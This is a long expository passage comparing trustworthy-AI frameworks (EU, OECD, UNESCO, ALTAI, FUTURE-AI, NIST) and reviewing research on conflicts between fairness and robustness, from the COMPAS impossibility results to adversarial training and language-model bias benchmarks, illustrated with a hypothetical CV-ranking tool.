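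The rules on explanation also changed. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The revised text still calls for giving them information to support a challenge, but it calls for a plain account of the factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". A vendor could argue that no plain account of a large model's reasoning is feasible, and a rejected applicant would have little to say in reply.

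### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. Member states apply it voluntarily, through laws or other measures. It contains four broad values, including human dignity and a flourishing environment, and ten principles that are more concrete.

The first principle is proportionality. An organisation that wants to use AI should show that the method suits a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, fits the context and has a rigorous scientific basis. Proportionality starts with whether to use a system, while the European requirements mostly concern how to build and run one. A company that wanted to judge applicants' honesty from their facial movements on video would first have to show that these movements reveal honesty, and good test results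 on its own data would hardly be enough.

The same principle rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The final European guidelines are less firm, because the expert group had dropped its flat statement against scoring by governments. But the principle does not define social scoring, so the police force that wants to rate residents by their likelihood of burglary could argue that it is forecasting crime, not scoring social conduct.

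UNESCO's member states adopted a separate principle for oversight, "human oversight and determination", which requires that ethical and legal responsibility can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts, but that choice remains theirs, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. If a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, a human should make the final determination. A job rejection is reversible in the sense that the applicant can apply elsewhere, but less so if every employer in the city uses the same tool.

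Oversight in this text also includes "inclusive public oversight". The European definitions concern people inside or close to the organisation that runs the system, such as a recruiter in the loop or a manager in command. Public oversight could mean that a data protection authority or a residents' panel examines the police software. Such a body could not correct individual scores in time, but it would not share the police force's interest in keeping the software.

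Fairness is also broader, covering access to AI for rural areas, speakers of different languages and poorer countries, as well as discrimination and effective remedies. The most technologically advanced countries also have a duty of solidarity towards the least advanced. A recruiter can do very little about wider access or solidarity between countries, but the text is addressed mainly to governments.

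To put the principles into practice, the Recommendation calls on states to introduce ethical impact assessments. Assessors identify a system's benefits and risks, including effects on human rights, marginalised groups, labour rights and the environment, and set out how to prevent, reduce and monitor harm. Governments should require a procedure that involves citizens, includes external review and is open to the public where appropriate. Before release, developers should also broadly test systems that threaten human rights, in real-world conditions if necessary. Real-world testing is in tension with the Montréal Declaration's ban on harmful tests. A real-world test of a ranking tool would need to protect applicants, for example by having a recruiter decide without seeing the scores.

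### Same requirements, different places

| | European guidelines (2019) | OECD (2024 text) | UNESCO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Own requirement, with safety | Own principle, with security and safety | Under safety and security |
| Human oversight | Own requirement, with human agency | A safeguard under human rights and fairness; override and shutdown under robustness | Own principle; final human decisions also under proportionality |
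| Substantive fairness | Own requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Under human rights; bias as a risk under accountability | Own principle, including fairness between countries |
| Procedural fairness | Redress under accountability | Information for challenges under transparency | Remedies under fairness; review of decisions under transparency |
| Societal impact | Own requirement, with the environment | Under inclusive growth and well-being | Across the values, the sustainability principle and the impact assessment |
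| Conflicts between requirements | Trade-off procedure under accountability | Principles considered as a whole, with no procedure | Case-by-case assessment, with limits on restricting rights |

All three texts cover the same topics, but a company that assigned each heading to a department would divide the work differently under each text. Under the OECD text, for instance, a safety team could be responsible for the off switch while lawyers handled the rest of oversight. Herrmann, who grouped the contents of 18 papers on guidelines, put even the stop button under autonomy, separate from safety.

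UNESCO's text is stricter than the OECD's on conflicts, because it requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. For the police software, this adds a legal test that the European trade-off procedure lacks. The force would have to show that it needs the residents' data to prevent burglaries, and that a less intrusive method, such as predicting which streets are at risk, would not be enough.

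Frameworks that use the same words can still differ in other ways. In *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, Pileggi (2026) tried to combine the European guidelines and Australia's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in a single ontology. An ontology is a machine-readable map of concepts and their relations, which lets software look up, for example, how two frameworks describe the same principle. Pileggi defined separate classes for frameworks, principles, requirements and fundamental rights, and linked entries from the two texts that he judged equivalent.

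Fairness is a principle in both the Australian and European frameworks, so the two entries were linked. Accountability was harder to link because it is a principle in the Australian framework but a requirement in the European one. The ontology allows the link because its rules do not forbid something from being both a principle and a requirement, although they do forbid it from being both a principle and a fundamental right.

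The links reconcile the frameworks' labels, but the principles under those labels still differ in content. The European principle of fairness includes the ability to contest a decision, while Australia has a separate principle of contestability. Australia's accountability principle includes enabling human oversight, which is a separate requirement in Europe. Software that treated the two accountability entries as identical could wrongly conclude that a company with good audits but no human oversight had met the Australian principle. Pileggi warned that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies and described the ontology as a prototype without external validation.

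### Why principles may not be enough

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, and that agreement on them may hide deep political and moral disagreement. Floridi and colleagues had treated the resemblance between AI principles and those of medical ethics as a strength, but Mittelstadt thought medicine can work with such abstract principles because it has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. They have proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and consent procedures. Finally, they can be sued or lose their licences for behaving badly.

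The developer of a ranking tool, by contrast, works for the vendor, whose customer is the employer. Neither the vendor nor the employer has a duty to put the applicant first, and no licensing body can stop the developer from practising. She may believe in fairness and still have no established way to turn it into a design choice.

Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020) argued in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* that the European guidelines leave too much to local discretion to foster trustworthy AI worldwide. Detailed questions might narrow that discretion and supply some of the method that Mittelstadt found missing.

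### The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020) published its revised questions as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) on 17 July 2020. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group used two public questionnaires, held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and collected examples of good practice online.

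ALTAI has a section for each of the seven European requirements. The group recommended that a mixed team complete it, which could include developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will use the system. The team may skip questions that do not fit its system and add its own. Before starting, it should separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The questions below are shortened, and the right-hand column applies them to the ranking tool.

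| Requirement | What ALTAI asks | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Have the overseers had specific training? | Whether the recruiter has time to use it |
| Oversight | Are there procedures against over-reliance? | Whether she ever overrules a ranking |
| Robustness | Is there a procedure for results with low confidence? | How many CVs it sends to her |
| Robustness | Is there a tested fallback plan? | Whether it can cope with a thousand applicants |
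| Fairness | Did the team consult affected communities on the definition of fairness? | Whether their views changed anything |
| Fairness | Does the team measure the definition it chose? | What result would be bad enough to stop the tool |
| Societal impact | Did the team act against loss of skill? | Whether recruiters can still rank by hand |

Some of ALTAI's questions are better than a simple list of principles would suggest. ALTAI warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some systems and recommends also looking at false positives and false negatives. A vendor who followed that advice would have to look beyond its 91 percent accuracy, but would still need to compare familiar and unfamiliar CVs to find the migrants and carers. ALTAI also covers "redress by design", which matters for applicants whom the tool rejects as its maker intended, because it means building in ways to detect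 and correct wrong decisions even when the system is working perfectly.

Most ALTAI questions, however, are about whether a procedure exists, not how well it works. A team can answer "yes" to the question on over-reliance by writing a paragraph in a manual. The question on involving stakeholders is weaker still, since a team can answer "yes" if it has only considered a mechanism for doing so. The expert group did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

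### What happened when people used ALTAI

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an early test of ALTAI, applied the list to a driver-assistance system called SMIRK by inventing a company and working out how it might answer. The paper found the list largely applicable and considered a compliant system possible. It recommended separate versions for a system's concept, development and operation, more industry-specific questions, and a more readable structure. Because the company was fictional, the exercise could show only that sensible answers exist, and a real company under pressure to launch a product might answer less carefully.

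ALTAI also exists as a web tool, built by a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. Users choose from set answers or type their own, and the tool produces recommendations and a spider diagram with a score for each requirement. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, found that users cannot see how much each question contributes to a score, or what the tool does with typed answers. Users therefore cannot tell whether their oversight score is low because their system lacks a stop button or because they have not trained its overseers.

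They also criticised how ALTAI treats fundamental rights. Private companies rarely carry out the separate rights assessment, and skipping it or doing badly in it has no significant effect on the ALTAI result. An employer could therefore receive a good diagram for a ranking tool without checking whether it discriminates unlawfully. The discrimination questions under fairness would catch some of this, but again only if the employer answered honestly.

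Two teams that used ALTAI on their own systems had difficulty with the same requirements. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, which estimates age from dental X-rays. AgeX scored lowest on human agency and oversight, at 3.66, and next lowest on societal and environmental well-being, at 3.75. In response to the oversight score, the developers added a disclaimer to the software that affirms their respect for human autonomy. A disclaimer may remind a dentist that the estimate could be wrong, but it gives her no new way to check it. Because the scoring weights are hidden, it is also impossible to say how much a better answer would have raised the score.

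*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes the other system, which combines a voice assistant with automated machine learning for factories. Oversight and societal well-being again scored lower than the other requirements, but ALTAI generated no recommendations for either, which the system's developers suspected was a limitation of the tool. Two self-assessments are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a research overview, found that evaluators can often use established metrics for technical requirements such as robustness, while human-centred requirements depend more on ethical, legal and cultural judgement. It is therefore much less obvious how a team should respond to a low score for autonomy than to a poor accuracy figure.

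Reviewers of ALTAI have mostly objected to its lack of a standard. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the criticism that ALTAI provides no criterion for assessment and makes businesses responsible for assessing themselves. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that it offers no guidance suited to an organisation's level of experience with AI ethics. The missing criterion and the self-assessment make each other worse, because a company using ALTAI alone supplies both the evidence and the standard. With a set standard, an outsider could at least dispute a company's claim to have met it, and outside assessors could apply their own judgement where no standard existed.

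### Outside assessors and a guideline for one profession

Z-Inspection is a process in which outside assessors evaluate an AI system using the European definition of trustworthy AI. They check for conflicts of interest, agree on the scope, and work through scenarios of how people use the system. They then describe the problems they find, link them to the seven requirements, and make recommendations.

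An independent team led by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari applied the process to a machine-learning system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. The team included philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, doctors and technical experts. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition, apparently because they gave the alerts too little weight or received them too late.

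ALTAI's question about over-reliance would have misdirected a team here. A purely technical assessment might also have stopped at the software's good detection rate. To find out why the alerts made so little difference, someone has to look at the dispatcher, the software and the call together. Assembling a team to do this is expensive, so an employer is unlikely to do it for every ranking tool. The outsiders also normally depend on the owner for access, and they cannot force it to follow their recommendations.

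FUTURE-AI, a healthcare guideline published in the BMJ in 2025, gives more specific instructions for a single field. A consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries wrote it, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for radiologists, describes it as the product of a Delphi consensus, a process in which experts answer successive rounds of questions, see how the group responded and may revise their views. This limits the influence of the loudest or most senior participants, but it measures agreement among the chosen experts, not whether their advice works.

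The six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means roughly that a tool should work beyond the hospital where its makers developed it. Thirty recommendations cover the stages from design to monitoring after deployment. Among other things, hospitals and developers should control the quality of inputs and outputs, show how uncertain a prediction is, train different kinds of users, and audit the tool periodically in case its performance drifts.

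Human oversight and societal impact are not among the six principles, but some recommendations support overseers better than a general duty of oversight would. One is to log the tool's predictions together with the clinicians' decisions. A hospital with such a log can see how often a radiologist disagrees with the software and, once the diagnosis is known, which of them was right. The same kind of log would show that the recruiter never overrides a ranking, which ALTAI's oversight questions might not reveal.

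Robustness and fairness are also more closely linked here. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that a tool's performance can change with the scanner's make and settings and the patients' demographics. If a poorer district's hospital has older scanners, testing the tool across scanner makes also partly tests whether poorer patients get worse diagnoses.

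These tools partly address Mittelstadt's objection. ALTAI gives developers a method, though not a proven one, and Z-Inspection adds some accountability to people outside the company. Neither creates a duty to put the affected person first or a penalty for ignoring the findings. FUTURE-AI has an advantage because clinicians who use medical AI already have such duties and can lose their licences, even if software developers cannot. Recruiters do not belong to a comparable profession, so a similar guideline for hiring would probably achieve less. Even in medicine, studies of AI tools in everyday clinical use remain scarce in dental and facial radiology, so it is hard to tell in that field whether following FUTURE-AI's thirty recommendations leads to better care.

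## Whether a system can be both robust and fair

The frameworks mostly treat robustness and fairness as goals that support each other. The OECD's 2019 text, for example, listed bias under robustness. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2016. The first problem they found was that several reasonable-sounding measures of fairness usually cannot all be met at once.

### COMPAS and its false positive rates

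In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

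| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who used the product, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

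*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap in those rates that started the argument remains.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were arguing about quantities tied together by arithmetic. Her equation is

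FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where, for any one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

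The derivation starts with a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly rates (1−FNR) × pN of them as high risk. If a share PPV of all high-risk ratings is correct, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for each correct rating, or (1−FNR) × pN × (1−PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this total by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

A tool could have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and still have different false positive rates. In group A, the base rate is 50 percent. The tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders, and because 80 percent of high ratings are correct, it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In group B, the base rate is 20 percent. The tool flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5 percent. A person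 who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B, although the tool's PPV and FNR are the same for both groups.

A court could order the vendor to bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 percent as well. By the equation, keeping PPV at 0.8 would then require a false negative rate of 80 percent, so the tool would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A. Chouldechova made the same calculation for Broward County and found that matching both the false positive rate and the PPV of white defendants would have meant missing about 70 percent of black reoffenders.

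She thought it might be better in at least some cases to let PPV differ between groups. With a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups, 89 percent of high ratings would be correct in group A and 67 percent in group B. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan pointed out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that if a score means different things in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

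Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for tools that give probabilities instead of a high or low rating. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk reoffend. The average score for reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score for non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

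Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If the average score is x for reoffenders and y for non-reoffenders, then p = px + (1−p)y. For fixed x and y, this equation has one solution for p, so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and every value of p works. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

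### What the theorem leaves open

It does not show that COMPAS was fair, or that the gap had to be as wide as it was. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, Broward's base rates would have made the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, so Northpointe's defenders could fairly say only that some gap was unavoidable.

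The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning scores, so a panel of judges estimating risk by hand faces the same conflict as software does. The proof covers only the scores. How people use them can also widen or narrow a disparity, which the experiments on human oversight examine.

The base rates also need care because they record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. For the hypothetical police force that wants to score residents for burglary, the outcome data would miss most burglaries. If officers catch offenders at different rates in different neighbourhoods, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates and part of the conflict between the measures.

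Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Which measure matters depends on what a rating does to people. If a high rating adds a year to a sentence, then at Broward's false positive rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would have served on average about eleven weeks more than white defendants who did not. If a high rating instead brings a place in a drug treatment programme, the people harmed are reoffenders who got no help because the tool rated them low risk. People can disagree about how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime, and more data would not settle it. The European guidelines' trade-off procedure leaves that choice to the organisation.

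### Adversarial training and its uneven effects

Robustness adds a second possible conflict. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Engineers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the usual defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out in a standard form:

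1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, search for the small change that most increases the model's error. The search moves in steps, each in a direction that makes the error worse, and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds a set limit.
3. Adjust the model so that it does better on the altered images.
4. Repeat with new batches, searching afresh each time because the model's weak points have moved.

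In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined which classes of image benefit when a system is made more robust. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally into ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

| Class | Error on ordinary images, normal training | Error on ordinary images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
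|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The normally trained model misclassified every attacked image, so its accuracy under attack was equally poor for all classes. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for every class, but least for cats. Cats also lost the most accuracy on ordinary images, where the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

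Xu and colleagues explained this with two classes of points, one compact and one spread out, separated by a straight boundary. The best boundary already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. Preparing for an attack amounts to moving the centres of the two classes closer together. This shifts the best boundary further into the spread-out class, which loses accuracy while the compact class gains some.

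The proposed remedy, Fair Robust Learning, measures the error of each class during training. When a class's error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points, the method can give that class more weight or train it against larger changes. Using both cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7 to 69.5 percent and its ordinary error by 7 points, while the average ordinary error rose from 15.5 to 17.0 percent. The trade-off is worthwhile, but it didn't fully solve the problem, because the worst class's ordinary error on test images was still almost 10 points above average, about twice the tolerance. Many other fixes followed, and *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the unevenness between classes in an existing model without retraining or attacking it.

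The migrants and carers in the hiring example resemble the spread-out cloud because their CVs vary more, but the experiment involved cats, not a protected group of people. Rivas and Frank (2026) came closer in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, which used US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Their attack altered six numerical fields, including age and weekly hours. The table gives their results for a small neural network under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners.

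| Training | Balanced accuracy | Men's lead in "high earner" predictions | Men's lead among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial with a fairness budget | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Here robustness helped fairness somewhat. The normal model favoured men by 18.6 points without an attack and by 24.2 points under attack. Adversarial training prevented nearly all of this increase but did not reduce the original gap. To reduce it, Rivas and Frank added a fairness budget, a cap on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, with a growing penalty for exceeding it. This halved the gap and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

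The last column shows a reversal, with the model with the budget recognising women more often than men among people who actually earned over $50,000. A team that reported only the first gap could claim success and miss this new disparity. For a simpler model, the strictest budget almost eliminated the first gap but left balanced accuracy under attack at 59 percent, below the 64 percent of a model with no protection. The study covers one dataset and three runs per setting, so the exact trade-off between fairness and robustness will differ elsewhere.

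### Training for the worst-off group

Robustness and fairness come closest to being the same goal when the threat is an unusual input instead of an attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied models that learn shortcuts that work for most examples. In one task, a model had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a model could do well by associating blond hair with women. The model's average accuracy was 94.8 percent, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 percent.

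Normal training minimises the average error. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the training data into groups and minimised the error of the group with the highest error. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group at first stayed at 41.1 percent. A large network can memorise its training data. This brings every group's training error close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. The method worked once they stopped the network from memorising, either by penalising large weights heavily or by ending training early. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.3 percent, and average accuracy fell to 91.8 percent.

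Giving up 3 points on average to gain 47 for the worst group would benefit applicants with unfamiliar CVs. The employer might be less willing to accept that trade-off, because most of its applicants are in the other group. The method also requires a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups someone thought to define. The vendor would have to know which past applicants were migrants or carers, and collecting such data raises privacy problems. A later section explains how the EU AI Act deals with them.

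### When the data come from somewhere else

Distribution shift occurs when a system receives data unlike its training data, such as scans from another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fairness persists under such a shift. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and measured how much more often a model missed a disease in one group than in another. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Several known methods, including the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues used, closed gaps on the Boston data with little loss of accuracy.

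Models that were more accurate on X-rays from Boston were generally more accurate on X-rays from elsewhere, including Spain and Vietnam, but fairness did not carry over in the same way. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The impossibility result also appeared in practice, since models with more equal error rates for detecting healthy patients tended to have less equal calibration.

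An earlier study of intensive-care models across US hospitals, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, also found that fairness and accuracy varied in different patterns between hospitals. A hospital that checks only accuracy after installing a tool could therefore miss a drop in fairness.

How to keep a model fair under distribution shift is less settled. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) argued that a remedy works only if it fits the kind of shift, and that real shifts are often more complicated than researchers assume. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features revealed least about a patient's age, sex or race were often the fairest at new sites. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena,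 Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reported some success in improving fairness by adding synthetic images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data.

Adding real data was a common remedy for bias in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. But *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) used intensive-care records and found no significant relationship between the number of patients added from a group and the change in the model's performance for that group. So the vendor of the ranking tool cannot assume that buying more CVs from migrants will fix the tool's errors on them.

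### Language models and reworded prompts

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or tables of patient and census data. A vendor building a CV-ranking tool today would probably use a language model. For language models, a basic form of robustness is giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Fairness tests need this consistency too, because a bias score that changes with the layout of the question is a poor basis for claims about the model.

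*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two established bias benchmarks. The 22 versions of the test differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. These choices typically explained between 55 and 90 percent of the variation in a model's score. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so the percentage compares the effect of formatting with chance, not with real differences between models. More worryingly, in the benchmark categories the paper plots, models moved through the whole range of ranks as the format changed, so a buyer's choice of format could determine which model looked fairest.

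Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, found smaller effects from wording alone. They gave eight models 200 stereotyped statements with five equivalent questions, and 17.1 percent of the answers changed at least once. Some of these changes were due to chance, since in a matched comparison three different wordings changed 10.5 percent of answers and three identical repeats changed 6.3 percent. Overall rankings were mostly stable across wordings, but 9 of 28 pairs of models swapped places when the type of task changed. The study also showed that a test can be improved without collecting more answers. With 200 answers per model, a test that used one template differed from the full benchmark's score by 10.6 points on average, while one that spread the same number of answers over many templates differed by 1.9.

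Some bias measurements are less fragile. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that read images, and the gaps between groups mostly stayed the same, with a few extreme exceptions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examined how language models rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a bias score near zero only because it rated nearly every place about 5 out of 10. Within that narrow band, it still rated people as less intelligent where infant mortality was higher, and this pattern persisted under every rewording except one that reversed the scale.

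Models may also behave better when the prompt reveals what is being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measurements of gender bias shifted when the prompt mentioned gender explicitly. Test results can also depend on which version of a model is tested. Companies often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found that, for many models, whether compression increased or reduced bias depended on the wording used, so results for the full model may not hold for the version a company sells.

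A stable system can still be unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested language models that grade call-centre workers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by then an old model, was perfectly consistent when it graded the same call again, yet its unfairness score was 10.57 percent. An employer who tested only for consistency would have approved it. DeepSeek-R1 was about as unfair and also inconsistent.

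### What a framework could ask for

A requirement to report errors for each group would cover much of this, if it applied both to the conditions in which people will use the system and to plausible changes in those conditions. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool retrains it for the worst-off group and then publishes these error rates (the figures are invented for this example).

| Test condition | Familiar CVs | Unfamiliar CVs | All CVs |
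|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own test data | 6% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Badly scanned CVs | 7% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Applicants to a different employer | 8% | 24% | 9.6% |

Again, the gap is not visible in the overall figures, and the vendor could use the first row to claim that the problem with unfamiliar CVs was nearly solved. Only the third row shows that migrants and carers applying to a new customer would face three times the error rate of other applicants, and the customer would still have to repeat the test on its own applicants.

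Such a table needs group sizes and margins of error beside it. If the 24 percent comes from 100 CVs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 32 percent, and with 20 CVs the figure would mean very little. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, recommends publishing several fairness measures together with their uncertainty. In its tests on synthetic patients, adjusting the cut-off for a positive result narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, while recalibrating the scores did so no more reliably than chance. A vendor that had used either method could truthfully report that it had "applied a bias correction".

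No framework can choose the right fairness measure for every system. The *Policy Brief* (2026) from THEMIS 5.0, a research project on trustworthy AI, recommends defining fairness for each use rather than using a universal score. A framework could still require the organisation to name its measure, and the result that would stop the system, before anyone sees the test data, which would be new in some fields. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 35 percent had tested their model at another centre, 14 percent had audited fairness and none had set a fairness threshold in advance.

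For a language model, the vendor should also test the version it sells with many different wordings. Gan and colleagues showed that this can take no more effort than asking one question 200 times. But developers may not do even easy checks unless asked, and handing the work to AI does not change that. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), AI agents built medical prediction models largely by themselves, and they checked the results by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments.

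## The US risk management framework of 2023 and its revision

The main US guidance on AI risk leaves organisations to set their own thresholds for robustness and fairness. In a 2020 law, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, to write a resource for managing AI risks. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's online overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months.

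NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The agency designed the framework for use in every sector, with every kind of AI, and under any country's laws. It is voluntary, and users may adopt only the parts they want.

### Seven characteristics and their arrangement

NIST's diagram of trustworthy AI has seven characteristics. One forms the base, five rest on it, and the seventh is a vertical box because it relates to all the others. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the CV-ranking tool.

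| Characteristic | Place in the diagram | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Base | Scores predict job performance and keep doing so |
| Safe | On the base | The tool does not endanger anyone's life, health or property |
| Secure and resilient | On the base | Hidden keywords do not raise a score, and the tool recovers after an attack |
| Explainable and interpretable | On the base | The recruiter can learn how the tool works and why it gave a certain score |
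| Privacy-enhanced | On the base | The tool does not expose or infer private facts, such as an illness |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | On the base | Migrants and carers do not bear far more of the mistakes |
| Accountable and transparent | Across all the others | Applicants can find out that a tool ranked them and who answers for it |

A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. It is reliable if it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions. NIST made validity and reliability the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI because it considers them necessary for trustworthiness. For example, a tool that ranked CVs at random could treat men and women identically and still be useless to the employer and insulting to the applicants.

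Placing transparency across the other characteristics also makes sense because it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair, although transparency guarantees neither. Onora O'Neill similarly argues that outsiders need evidence they can use to judge who deserves trust.

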